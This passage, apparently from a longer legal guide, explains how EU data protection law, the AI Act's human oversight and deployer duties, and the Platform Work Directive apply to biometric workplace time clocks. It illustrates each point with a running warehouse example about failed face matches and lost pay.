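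Türkiye has taken the strictest position. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, its data protection authority found in a decision of 2 June 2026 that no Turkish law explicitly provides for biometric attendance tracking, that employees' consent is not freely given, and that biometrics are disproportionate for such a limited administrative purpose. The authority lists cards, PINs, paper sheets and supervised manual registration as sufficient. Daily Sabah reports that the prohibition applies even when workers explicitly consent. The decision has no force in the EU, and six months later the Spanish authority moved in the opposite direction.

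Spanish decisions already depended heavily on the workplace. The high court of Galicia awarded a worker €7,000 because her employer had imposed face recognition for access without her explicit consent, although a card would have worked. In the COPE radio interview *José Luis Piñar, experto en protección de datos* (2026), a former head of the AEPD stresses that the court found this particular use disproportionate but did not declare the technology illegal.

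A meat company, on the other hand, was allowed to keep its fingerprint clock. It used cards in its offices and fingerprints only in the production area, where protective equipment made other methods difficult. The AEPD closed the complaint because it considered the system proportionate, according to Segre's *Aval en la huella dactilar en el registro de la jornada laboral*. That account comes from the firm that acted as the company's data protection officer, so it probably presents the decision favourably. Still, limiting fingerprints to an area where other methods are difficult is much easier to defend than installing face terminals across a whole site out of general preference.

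### The data protection impact assessment

The employer has to make this case in writing before the first worker enrols. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. This test is separate from the AI Act's high-risk class. The AEPD considers all biometric attendance recording to be high risk under the GDPR, so even a simple face clock that Article 14 of the AI Act does not cover needs an assessment.

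The AEPD's decision against the football club FC Barcelona (case PS-00450-2024) shows what such a document must contain. The club had used face and voice recognition while updating its membership records, as datenschutz notizen's *Spanish AEDP v FC Barcelona DPIA required for processing biometric data* describes. On 18 December 2025 the authority fined it €500,000, a date and sum that Fierro Rodríguez, in *El ilícito uso de la biometría para el censo del FC Barcelona*, confirms. The violation concerned the assessment. According to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*, Article 35(7) requires at least four things:

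- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures planned to address those risks

The club failed on several of these. Its description listed members' names, ID numbers, member numbers and "image (photograph)", but not the facial biometric data that the software derived from selfies and identity documents. The omission matters because an organisation that has not recognised that it processes biometric data cannot judge whether it needs to. The warehouse would make the same mistake if it wrote "staff photograph" and left out the 500 templates on its server. Its assessment should also give the number of proven frauds, explain why cards with spot checks would not be enough, and deal with the risk that a false rejection costs someone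 a morning's pay. If the risk remains high despite the measures, the employer has to consult the authority before it starts.

Offering an alternative to biometrics does not excuse a poor impact assessment. The airport operator Aena told the AEPD that its face recognition was voluntary and that passengers could identify themselves in other ways. OKDiario's *El BOE publica la sanción de 10 millones a Aena* reports that the authority still fined it €10,043,002 under Article 35 of the GDPR, because the assessment lacked the required rigour and Aena had continued despite unfavourable reports. Aena called the fine disproportionate and said it would go to court. Attendance systems have led to smaller fines. ECIJA's *Resolución sancionadora de la AEPD por uso de datos biométricos* describes one of €365,000 for a fingerprint clock, imposed for an insufficient assessment, poor information to workers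 and inadequate security.

A good assessment does not make biometric attendance recording lawful if no exception under Article 9 of the GDPR applies. The AEPD also warned in 2023 that an employer may not use a biometric clock that automatically affects pay if no one has the power to reverse the result.

### Biometric data that the worker controls

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would add an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR for biometric verification where the biometric data or the means of verification remain under the person's sole control. El Derecho also describes the condition as control over either the data or the means, but Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* describes it as control over both. If either is enough, an employer could store an encrypted template on its own server as long as only the worker held the key.

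The warehouse's current terminal would not qualify under either version, because the employer holds all the templates and can read them. To qualify, the employer would have to move each template to the worker's badge or phone, or give up its ability to decrypt the templates. The exception would still not cover identification.

The proposal is not yet law. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and added safeguards to the exception. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes that Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so the final text still had to be negotiated. An earlier Council draft limited biometric verification to cases where it is necessary and proportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The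 law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EU's data protection bodies welcome the exception but want the accompanying recital to favour less intrusive methods where reasonable. So employers may still have to explain why a card is not enough, even if the change passes.

### Emotion recognition

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers systems that use biometric data. The ban would apply to an attendance terminal that photographs workers and reports which ones look angry, and to exam software that infers nervousness from a student's face. Consent does not lift the ban.

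Under recital 18, physical states such as pain and tiredness do not count as emotions, so the ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover a camera that checks whether a forklift driver is drowsy. The GDPR still applies. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission limits the ban's safety exception to protecting life and health and excludes interests such as preventing theft or fraud. An employer therefore cannot rely on the exception to scan faces for signs of dishonesty at clock-in.

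## What must the person overseeing the system be able to do?

Suppose the warehouse's terminal also flags late arrivals to managers, which makes it high-risk under the Commission's draft, and that the employer has a lawful basis for using it. Article 14 then determines what the overseer, here a shift supervisor, must be able to see and do. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 14* gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026. Only the last of the article's five short paragraphs is about a particular kind of system.

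Article 14 is mainly a design rule. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes the provider responsible for that. Article 14 places no duties on the overseer, so a terminal with a screen that allows effective oversight still complies if the supervisor ignores the screen all morning. The employer's duties are in Article 26.

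### Who designs the oversight

Under Article 14(2), oversight has to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy. A provider therefore can't easily justify a poor camera by saying that a supervisor will correct its errors. For a time clock, the main risks are to fundamental rights. Article 14(2) also covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a manager treating every failed match as attempted fraud.

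Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build a measure into the product, where technically feasible, or specify it for the employer to carry out. A screen that lists failed matches and lets the supervisor enter a time is a built-in measure. Measures for the employer include posting a supervisor at the gate from 05:45 to 06:15 and comparing the terminal's clock with a reference clock every morning. The provider has to identify either type of measure before the sale.

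artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in limits that it cannot override itself. The terminal might, for example, be unable to suspend a worker's account or delete a failed check, whatever score the matcher returns.

Article 14(1) requires the system's design, including its interface, to make oversight effective. This makes it difficult for a provider to save on software by leaving everything to the employer's staff, even though Article 14(3) accepts either type of measure. An instruction to review doubtful matches is useless if the screen doesn't show which matches are doubtful. In its non-binding oversight guide of 10 December 2025, AESIA (2025) also expects the provider to supply the interface, and notes that such interfaces are usually still rudimentary for AI systems.

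### Five powers at the clock-in screen

Article 14(4) requires providers to give overseers five powers "as appropriate and proportionate", so the strength of each power can vary with the harm an error can cause. In AESIA's example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor has to approve each dose before the patient takes it. A supervisor can correct most clock-in errors hours later, if she does so before payroll runs. It is less clear whether a provider may leave out a power altogether because the risk is low. There is no case law because the article does not apply yet, so a provider that omits a power should be ready to explain why.

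Point (a) covers understanding the system's capabilities and limits and monitoring it for anomalies, so a screen that shows only that the terminal is online would not satisfy it. The warehouse expects about 10 failed matches a day. If failures were independent, 20 or more would occur on only about one day in 290, so a morning with 40 failures almost certainly has a common cause, such as low sun or a dirty lens. The supervisor can notice this if the screen shows today's count next to the usual one. She also needs a count for each worker, because the daily total can look normal while the same few people keep failing. Some errors have nothing to do with faces, so the screen should also show whether the terminal's clock is right and whether any entries are waiting to upload.

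Point (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. This applies especially to systems that inform or recommend human decisions, as a lateness flag does. No screen can guarantee awareness, but a badly designed one can encourage the bias. If a screen labels a failed match "suspected fraud" and preselects the confirm button, the supervisor has to override the default to reach any other conclusion. A better screen would show her the two photographs and ask whether they are of the same person before displaying the result. AESIA also recommends a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes to test whether people catch them. It would limit the mode to test environments because people might act on those mistakes in live use.

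Under point (c), the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. A raw score is of little help unless she also knows why the check failed. A low score may call for a new photograph, a missing template may mean the person needs to be enrolled, and a failed live-person test may call for a look at who is standing there. AESIA suggests counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. At the gate, this could be a message that the picture was too dark and that a brighter one might have passed. The worst design displays "no match" as "absent", because even a careful supervisor will then misunderstand what the system found.

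Point (d) has the most direct effect on pay. The overseer must be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The supervisor decides not to use the terminal when she lets a worker with a bandaged face sign a sheet instead, and she disregards a lateness flag by taking no action on it. She overrides a failed match by entering the time, 05:56, herself. If the terminal has credited a worker's hours to a colleague, she reverses the error by moving the hours back. A product that only lets her send a request to head office does not meet point (d), unless someone there is the overseer and answers in time.

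Overriding the AI system's output may not correct the worker's pay. Article 14 refers to that output, while pay depends on the attendance record, which may be in another vendor's payroll program. If the supervisor fills in a missing entry at the terminal after payroll has imported the record, the worker can still lose a morning's pay. Although a provider could argue that this is the payroll vendor's responsibility, the better reading is that the provider has to pass corrections on to payroll or tell the employer how to do it, because oversight is meant to reduce risks to people's rights and an override that leaves the worker unpaid does not do that.

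Finally, point (e) requires a way to intervene in the system's operation, or to stop it through a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe stop would keep the entries already made, make no further match decisions and direct workers to the fallback. Unplugging the terminal at 05:55 does not meet this requirement if it leaves 300 workers with blanks in payroll. AESIA expects every high-risk system to have a means of immediate deactivation, and mentions a continuity plan for restoring the process. Someone on site also has to be able to stop the terminal, because a vendor help desk that opens at nine cannot do it for a shift that starts at six.

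Article 14 does not expressly list a power to change the threshold. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter counts adjusting a system's risk settings as part of basic human oversight. At a time clock this could easily go wrong, because a supervisor with a long queue has a strong reason to lower the threshold and gets no complaints about false acceptances. It is safer to let her see the setting but reserve changes for someone who has measured both error rates.

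### What the employer has to add

The supervisor needs enough time to use the screen, however good it is. Article 26(1), as set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, requires the deployer, here the employer, to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the provider's instructions for use. The employer must therefore carry out the measures that the provider specifies for it under Article 14(3). If the instructions require a review of every failed match during the same shift, the employer needs enough staff to do the reviews. At three minutes each, 10 failures take half an hour a day. If the terminal performs like a border kiosk, with 33 to 132 failures a day, the reviews take between 1 hour 39 minutes and 6 hours 36 minutes. An employer should therefore read the instructions before buying the terminal.

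Under Article 26(2), the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. For a time clock, competence includes knowing the rota and the shift rules, since comparing photographs won't reveal a wrong time. Authority means that the supervisor can enter a time that differs from the system's without first persuading the manager responsible for the lateness figures. Support mostly means giving the supervisor enough time for oversight and providing a trained replacement when she is ill.

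Article 26(5) requires the employer to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, also lists the duty to inform others and suspend use if a risk arises. The employer decides whether to suspend use, and a suspension can last for weeks, while the supervisor's stop deals with a single morning. One wrongly rejected worker probably would not justify suspension, but evidence that the terminal keeps rejecting workers with darker skin might. Because the monitoring duty relies on the instructions, an employer can follow them closely and never find such a pattern if the provider doesn't tell employers to compare failure rates between groups.

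### Auditable, interruptible and correctable

A company inviting bids for a time clock might ask for a system that is auditable, interruptible and correctable. Article 14 does not use these words, so a vendor could meet all three requirements in some sense without complying with the Act.

"Interruptible" corresponds to the stop function in Article 14(4)(e). Unplugging any terminal interrupts it, but the Act also requires the halt to leave the system in a safe state. "Correctable" is closest to the powers to override and reverse in Article 14(4)(d). A buyer who uses the word probably has the attendance record in mind, but the Act mentions only the AI system's output.

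"Auditable" has no single equivalent in Article 14(4). Points (a) and (c) let the overseer understand, monitor and interpret the system while it is running, but an auditor usually arrives months later and depends on the system logs that Article 12 requires. A terminal could show the supervisor everything live but keep no record for an auditor to examine. AESIA addresses part of this problem by asking for a record of both the system's proposal and the human's final action, so that an auditor can see where they differed.

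None of the three words covers automation bias. A buyer would do better to list the five points of Article 14(4) in the contract and describe what each one means at the buyer's own gate.

### How many results a person has to check

Article 14 doesn't specify whether a person must approve each result before it takes effect. In its guide, AESIA distinguishes between "human in the loop", where someone validates every action beforehand, and "human on the loop", where the system acts and someone can reverse the action later. It generally recommends prior validation for high-risk systems, even at high volumes, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. But it also acknowledges that human involvement in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

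For the warehouse, prior approval of all 1,000 daily checks would take almost three hours at ten seconds each, nearly all of it spent on workers the terminal had recognised correctly. It makes more sense to require a human decision before a failed match reduces someone's pay or a lateness flag leads to a warning, and to review samples of successful matches afterwards. This fits AESIA's reason for preferring prior validation, because an unpaid worker may miss a rent payment before anyone reverses the error. But sampling will catch only some false matches, so workers also need to see which hours the system has credited to them.

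### The two-person check

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also requires a check by at least two competent people, which would make ceiling cameras very expensive for the warehouse. The reason given in the recital is that an incorrect match can have serious consequences. National or EU law can waive the check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

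The check covers only the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III. A face clock that is high-risk because it monitors workers is not covered, even if an employer dismisses someone based on its records. One reasonable argument for this limit is that a person misidentified by a ceiling camera may not know that the system tried to identify them, whereas a worker at a terminal can usually see that it has refused her. The argument is weaker for a terminal that searches all 500 templates, because a worker whose hours are credited to a colleague may still see the usual green light.

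The wording also leaves a gap when ceiling cameras miss a worker. Two people have to confirm an identification before the employer acts on it, and in this case there is none to confirm. On a literal reading, the employer could treat her as absent without anyone checking. The two-person check protects workers against false matches but probably not against false rejections, which are more likely to cost them a day's pay.

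The recital makes "separately verified" a fairly light requirement. The two people may belong to the same organisation or to different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. One supervisor logging in under two names would clearly not meet the requirement. The check should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays, and it can be enough for the system to record both verifications automatically in its logs. The recital does not address whether the second person may see the first one's answer. But a confirmation is hardly separate if the second person only approves what the first one wrote, so each should at least look at the images and decide independently.

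AESIA's oversight guide makes the scope of Article 14(5) unclear. It describes identification as a search of a complete database and recognition as a search within a limited group, such as the people allowed into a building, and then stresses that the Act concerns identification. But the Act's definition, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires only a comparison with the data of people stored in a database, and sets no minimum size. A provider of ceiling cameras should not assume that a database of 500 employees is too small to be covered, especially as AESIA's own logging guide applies the rule to attendance.

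### Guidelines and standards still in preparation

Providers have little official guidance on how to build this. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification and leave the requirements for high-risk systems to later guidelines. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a news item on a Commission website, announced that guidance on those requirements would follow in 2026. A list reposted in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also includes guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers. No draft of either appears to have come out by early December 2026.

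The Commission has made more progress on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27. It is seeking comments on the template until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Certain deployers must complete the assessment before they use a high-risk system, and it must describe how they will implement human oversight. The requirement would generally apply to a public pension office that checks faces before it pays benefits, but not to a private warehouse.

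The most detailed text on oversight is a draft European standard, prEN 18229-3. According to the German standards body's entry for it, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as covering requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it is written more for the terminal's maker than for the warehouse.

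The table of contents that DIN publishes shows that the draft has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and another for the transition to a safe state. A provider that offers a single "correct" button may therefore have to show that the button does all three. The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, so it does not treat approval of every result as the only model. It also has clauses on reaction times, overloaded overseers and testing for automation bias. For remote biometric identification, it covers the independence of reviewers and technical means to block unreviewed results.

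Buyers should check the number of the standard they cite. AESIA's guide and a page by the German engineering association VDE still refer to 18229-1, which was then meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. The standards committee has since split it, and part 1 now covers only logging, as iTeh's *prEN 18229-1* shows. Transparency has moved to part 2, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes. A contract that requires compliance with part 1 therefore no longer covers human oversight. Even part 3 will not give providers a legal presumption of compliance until the standards bodies have adopted it and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

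### What the worker at the terminal can do

Article 14(4) gives powers only to the people the employer assigns to oversight, not to the person being checked. A worker whom the terminal rejects at 05:56 can't use Article 14 to make the supervisor look at her case, to see her score or to insist on signing a sheet instead. The article sets no deadline for an override and does not oblige the supervisor to make one. If the supervisor leaves an attendance record wrongly blank, the terminal can still comply with Article 14 because it allowed her to correct the record. The employer may have breached Article 26 if the supervisor had no training or time, but that breach alone does not get the worker paid.

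Article 26(7) of the Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk system at the workplace, that the workers will be subject to it (European Commission, *Article 26*). The paragraph doesn't require the notice to name the overseer or explain how to reach them.

AESIA goes further in its example of a system that proposes benefits for poor families. It wants the system to explain in plain language why it refused an application and what the family would need to qualify. At the warehouse, the equivalent would be a terminal message giving the reason for the failed match and the name of the supervisor on duty. This would cost the provider very little, but AESIA's guide is not binding, so it does not entitle a worker to demand such a message.

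## What rights does a person have to challenge a failed check or a wrong attendance record?

Article 14 gives its powers to the overseer, so a worker who wants a wrong record corrected has to rely on other rules. Most are in the GDPR and apply to any biometric clock. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but only for high-risk systems. A separate directive protects people who work through platforms.

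Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a warehouse worker taps her badge at 07:58 for an 08:00 shift, and the terminal rejects her face. People are queuing behind her, so she goes to her workstation. At 09:00 the supervisor notices she has no entry and sends her back to the terminal, which now accepts her. The payroll program marks her absent for the first hour and pays her €15 less.

### Eight rights and their limits

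| Right | When it applies | Time limit | Main weakness | If the system is not high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (GDPR, Article 15) | The employer processes her personal data | One month | It changes nothing by itself | Applies |
| Rectification (GDPR, Article 16) | Her data is inaccurate or incomplete | Without undue delay, with a reply within one month | The employer may dispute the error | Applies |
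| Restriction (GDPR, Article 18) | She contests the accuracy of her data | Reply within one month | It does not get her paid | Applies |
| Human intervention and contest (GDPR, Article 22(3)) | A permitted, solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect | Reply within one month | It does not cover decisions in which a person plays a real part | Applies |
| Notice to workers (AI Act, Article 26(7)) | An employer plans to use a high-risk system at work | Before first use | It is only a notice | Does not apply |
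| Notice to people subject to decisions (AI Act, Article 26(11)) | An Annex III system makes decisions about people or assists with them | None stated | It is only a notice | Does not apply |
| Complaint (AI Act, Article 85) | Anyone has grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act | None stated | The authority need not settle her case | Covers only breaches of the Act's other rules |
| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | A decision based on a high-risk system's output has a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful | None stated | It includes no right to a correction | Does not apply |

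The employer can extend the GDPR's one-month limit for responding by two months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month.

### What she can see

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a worker to a free copy of the personal data her employer holds about her. For a failed check, this should include the attendance record for that day, the log of the attempt, the match score, her enrolment photograph and template, and any note the supervisor made. She does not have to give a reason, but she will get a more useful answer if she says which terminal she used and exactly when.

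The log may help her challenge the record. The terminal compares a worker's face only with the template linked to the badge, so a failed attempt under her number at 07:58 suggests that she was there, although a colleague could have tapped her badge. A terminal that searches all 500 templates would have recorded only an unknown face, which is much weaker evidence.

Camera footage of a worker at the entrance is also her personal data, although the employer may have to blur her colleagues. An employer that deletes footage after two weeks could answer her access request on time but have no footage left to give her. She can prevent this by asking the employer, under Article 18 of the GDPR, to keep footage it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim.

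The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal could make such requests easier to refuse. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases. They found that an employer could argue that it is a misuse of the right of access to gather evidence for an employment dispute, as the warehouse worker wants to do. Employers currently have to prove that a request is excessive. The proposal would reduce that burden, according to Mondaq's *EU Omnibus*.

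The Council has been more cautious. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital): Presidency note* (June 2026), the Presidency rejected a suggestion that employers should need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive or abusive. Under the Council's October position, as Lewis Silkin describes it, the employer would have to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as sending many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A single request about one morning's record would not meet that test. These proposals are not yet law.

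### Correcting the record

Article 16 of the GDPR lets the worker have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, but she has to challenge the right record. The log entry "no match at 07:58" is accurate because the terminal failed to match her. The error is in the attendance record, where the payroll program turned a missing clock-in into an absence. If the employer checks only the log, it could correctly tell her that the log contains no mistake.

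If the employer corrects the attendance record, Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires it to report the correction to everyone who received the wrong data, including any outside payroll firm. If the employer refuses to correct the record, it must give the worker its reasons within a month and tell them that they can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

While the employer checks a worker's claim that her attendance record is wrong, she can also demand restriction under Article 18 of the GDPR. The employer may then store the disputed absence but generally may not use it without her consent, for example to support a warning for lateness. There are exceptions, including for legal claims. Restriction helps less with pay, because a payroll program that pays only for recorded hours will leave the disputed hour unpaid even if the employer may not use the "absent" entry.

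### When a match score counts as a decision

Levitina (2024), in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, explains that Article 22(1) of the GDPR is worded as an individual right but works as a general ban. The ban covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It has exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law. If the employer relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) entitles the worker to give her side, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

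If nobody looked at the failed match before the payroll program deducted the €15, the decision was solely automated. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 treat an effect on someone's contractual rights as a legal effect, and the right to wages is a contractual right. On that reading, the deduction has a legal effect even if €15 is too little to be significant, as the employer might argue.

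A supervisor who clicks "confirm" on every absence is a harder case. According to Levitina, superficial involvement does not count under the same guidelines. The person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider more than the automated result.

In its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the EU Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The EU judges were concerned that people would have no protection if the score did not count as a decision, because the agency could deny having decided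 anything and the bank could not explain the score.

A match score can play the same role. The warehouse has about 220 false rejections a month. If the supervisor confirmed 210 of them as absences without checking where the workers were, she would be drawing strongly on the terminal's result, and the decision would still fall under Article 22 despite her click. If she phoned each work area first, the decision would be her own.

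Article 22 covers automated processing in general, and profiling is only one example. This weakens an objection an employer could raise, that SCHUFA's score predicted how a person would behave while a match score only measures how alike two templates are. It is less clear that the same gap in protection exists at the warehouse, where one employer controls both the terminal and the payroll. The gap partly exists if only the vendor can explain the score.

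Article 22(4) of the GDPR sets a stricter rule for biometric data. A solely automated decision may rest on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases with suitable safeguards. The employment law exception in Article 9(2)(b), which might make the face clock itself lawful, does not permit such a decision. An employer that relies on that exception therefore needs a person to decide before a failed match costs anyone money.

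Article 22 of the GDPR protects workers well until the employer adds a competent reviewer. The decision then falls outside Article 22, and the worker loses the right to contest it under Article 22(3), even if the reviewer gets it wrong. Levitina points out that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for reviewers, and argues that employers should assess them as well as the software.

No amendment to Article 22 has been adopted. The Commission wanted to restructure the article, but the first Council draft dropped those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus): Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that the April draft also kept the ban and its exceptions, but that a recital loosened the exception for contracts. Under that recital, an automated decision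 could count as necessary even if a person could have made it instead. Employers could then claim the exception more easily, even in a case like the warehouse, where the supervisor can review ten failures in half an hour.

### What an explanation has to contain

For decisions under Article 22, the right of access also covers "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the EU Court explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk.

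The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

A useful explanation of a failed match would be that the terminal compared the employee's picture from 07:58 with her enrolment photograph from March, that the score fell just short of the threshold, and that the new picture was badly underexposed. Neither the score of 0.562 alone nor a description of the neural network would explain why the match failed. The vendor could test whether light was the cause by running the comparison again with the picture from 09:00, which passed. If the employer has already deleted both pictures, it can only explain how the system works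 in general, which is probably not enough.

The vendor may argue that the threshold or the matching method is a trade secret. Under the ruling, the employer must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the vendor's interest against the worker's and decides how much she may see.

These requirements apply to decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a supervisor really reviewed the absence, the employer must still give the worker a copy of her data, but may not have to explain the system's logic.

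### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. It applies when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the decision. The worker can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. At the warehouse, the employer would have to explain whether the supervisor looked at anything besides the failed match. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a worker with a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR would normally use the GDPR.

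The two notice duties in Article 26 help mainly by making people aware of a system they could ask about. Article 26(7) requires notice to workers and their representatives, and Article 26(11) requires it for anyone subject to decisions that a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make, such as a benefit claimant whose payments depend on a face check. Neither duty requires the employer or authority to notify people each time a check fails.

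A complaint under Article 85 goes to the market surveillance authority. It can prompt an inspection of the terminal, but the authority uses complaints to guide its supervision and does not have to decide whether the worker was late. A complaint under the GDPR is stronger because she can take the data protection authority to court if it doesn't tell her about progress or an outcome within three months.

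The worker cannot use Article 26 or Article 86 in December 2026, and she may still be unable to use them after December 2027 if the warehouse keeps its old terminal.

### Stronger rights for platform workers

A courier in the same situation would have much clearer rights under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It covers platforms, meaning services that operate at least partly online, organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, and use automated monitoring or decision-making. An app that supplies the warehouse with temporary workers could be a platform, though the warehouse is not. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) calls it a common misconception that the directive covers only gig-economy companies.

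The directive applies whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk, and its chapter on automated systems generally protects self-employed people as well as employees. It also covers systems that only support a decision, so a platform can't avoid the rules by having someone click "confirm".

Article 7 prohibits platforms from establishing a person's identity by comparing their biometric data with the stored biometric data of people in a database, even if the person consents. The recitals explain that the ban covers identification but not verification that is otherwise lawful. A platform may therefore still compare a courier's selfie with her own enrolment photograph if it complies with the GDPR, but it may not search the selfie against all its couriers to see whether someone has opened a second account.

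Under Article 10, platforms need enough staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee and override individual decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing that work, a protection that Article 26 of the AI Act does not offer. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect people, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

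Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. This seems to rule out an app that locks a courier out automatically when her selfie fails. A platform might argue that asking for another selfie is not a restriction, which is reasonable if the retry takes ten seconds, but hardly if the lockout makes her miss her shift.

If the platform refuses her payment or suspends her account, Article 11 requires it to give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the necessary training and authority. She or her representative can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks.

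If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision, or compensate her if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, and stop using the system if necessary.

The two-week period for correcting an unlawful refusal starts when the platform refuses payment, but the two-week period for replying starts when the courier asks for a review. If the platform refuses payment on 7 December, it has until 21 December to correct an unlawful refusal. If the courier asks for a review only on 17 December, the reply isn't due until 31 December, ten days after the correction deadline. It therefore makes sense for her to ask on the day of the refusal.

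Courts must be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. If a courier shows facts suggesting that the platform dismissed her for using her rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. Data protection authorities enforce the data rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

One weakness is that Article 11 excludes people who are "business users" under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms, which may include some genuinely self-employed drivers. The Commission has proposed repealing that regulation. In its April note, the Council Presidency wanted to keep several of the regulation's articles indefinitely, but not the one on restrictions and suspensions.

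### Which countries have acted

EU governments had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian news report that draws on EUobserver, lists only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as meeting the deadline, and says Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have implemented parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted three countries that had done so, not including Lithuania, and found that eight had not published a draft.

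Germany was one of the eight, and its upper house of parliament had called for a bill in September (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Poland published a draft in August. The Czech Republic also published one that month, and its main provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Spain and Belgium already had platform laws, but Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* describes them as presuming that platform workers are employees. That presumption does not by itself give a courier the right to have a failed selfie check reviewed within two weeks.

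The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a courier in Germany generally can't enforce it against a private platform until German law contains the rules. German courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that most countries had not notified it of their measures (Europinione, *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma*, 2026). The Commission can take late governments to court, and Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for transposing the whistleblower directive late. Until national law changes, the courier has the same GDPR rights as the warehouse worker.

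### The missing hour, from request to answer

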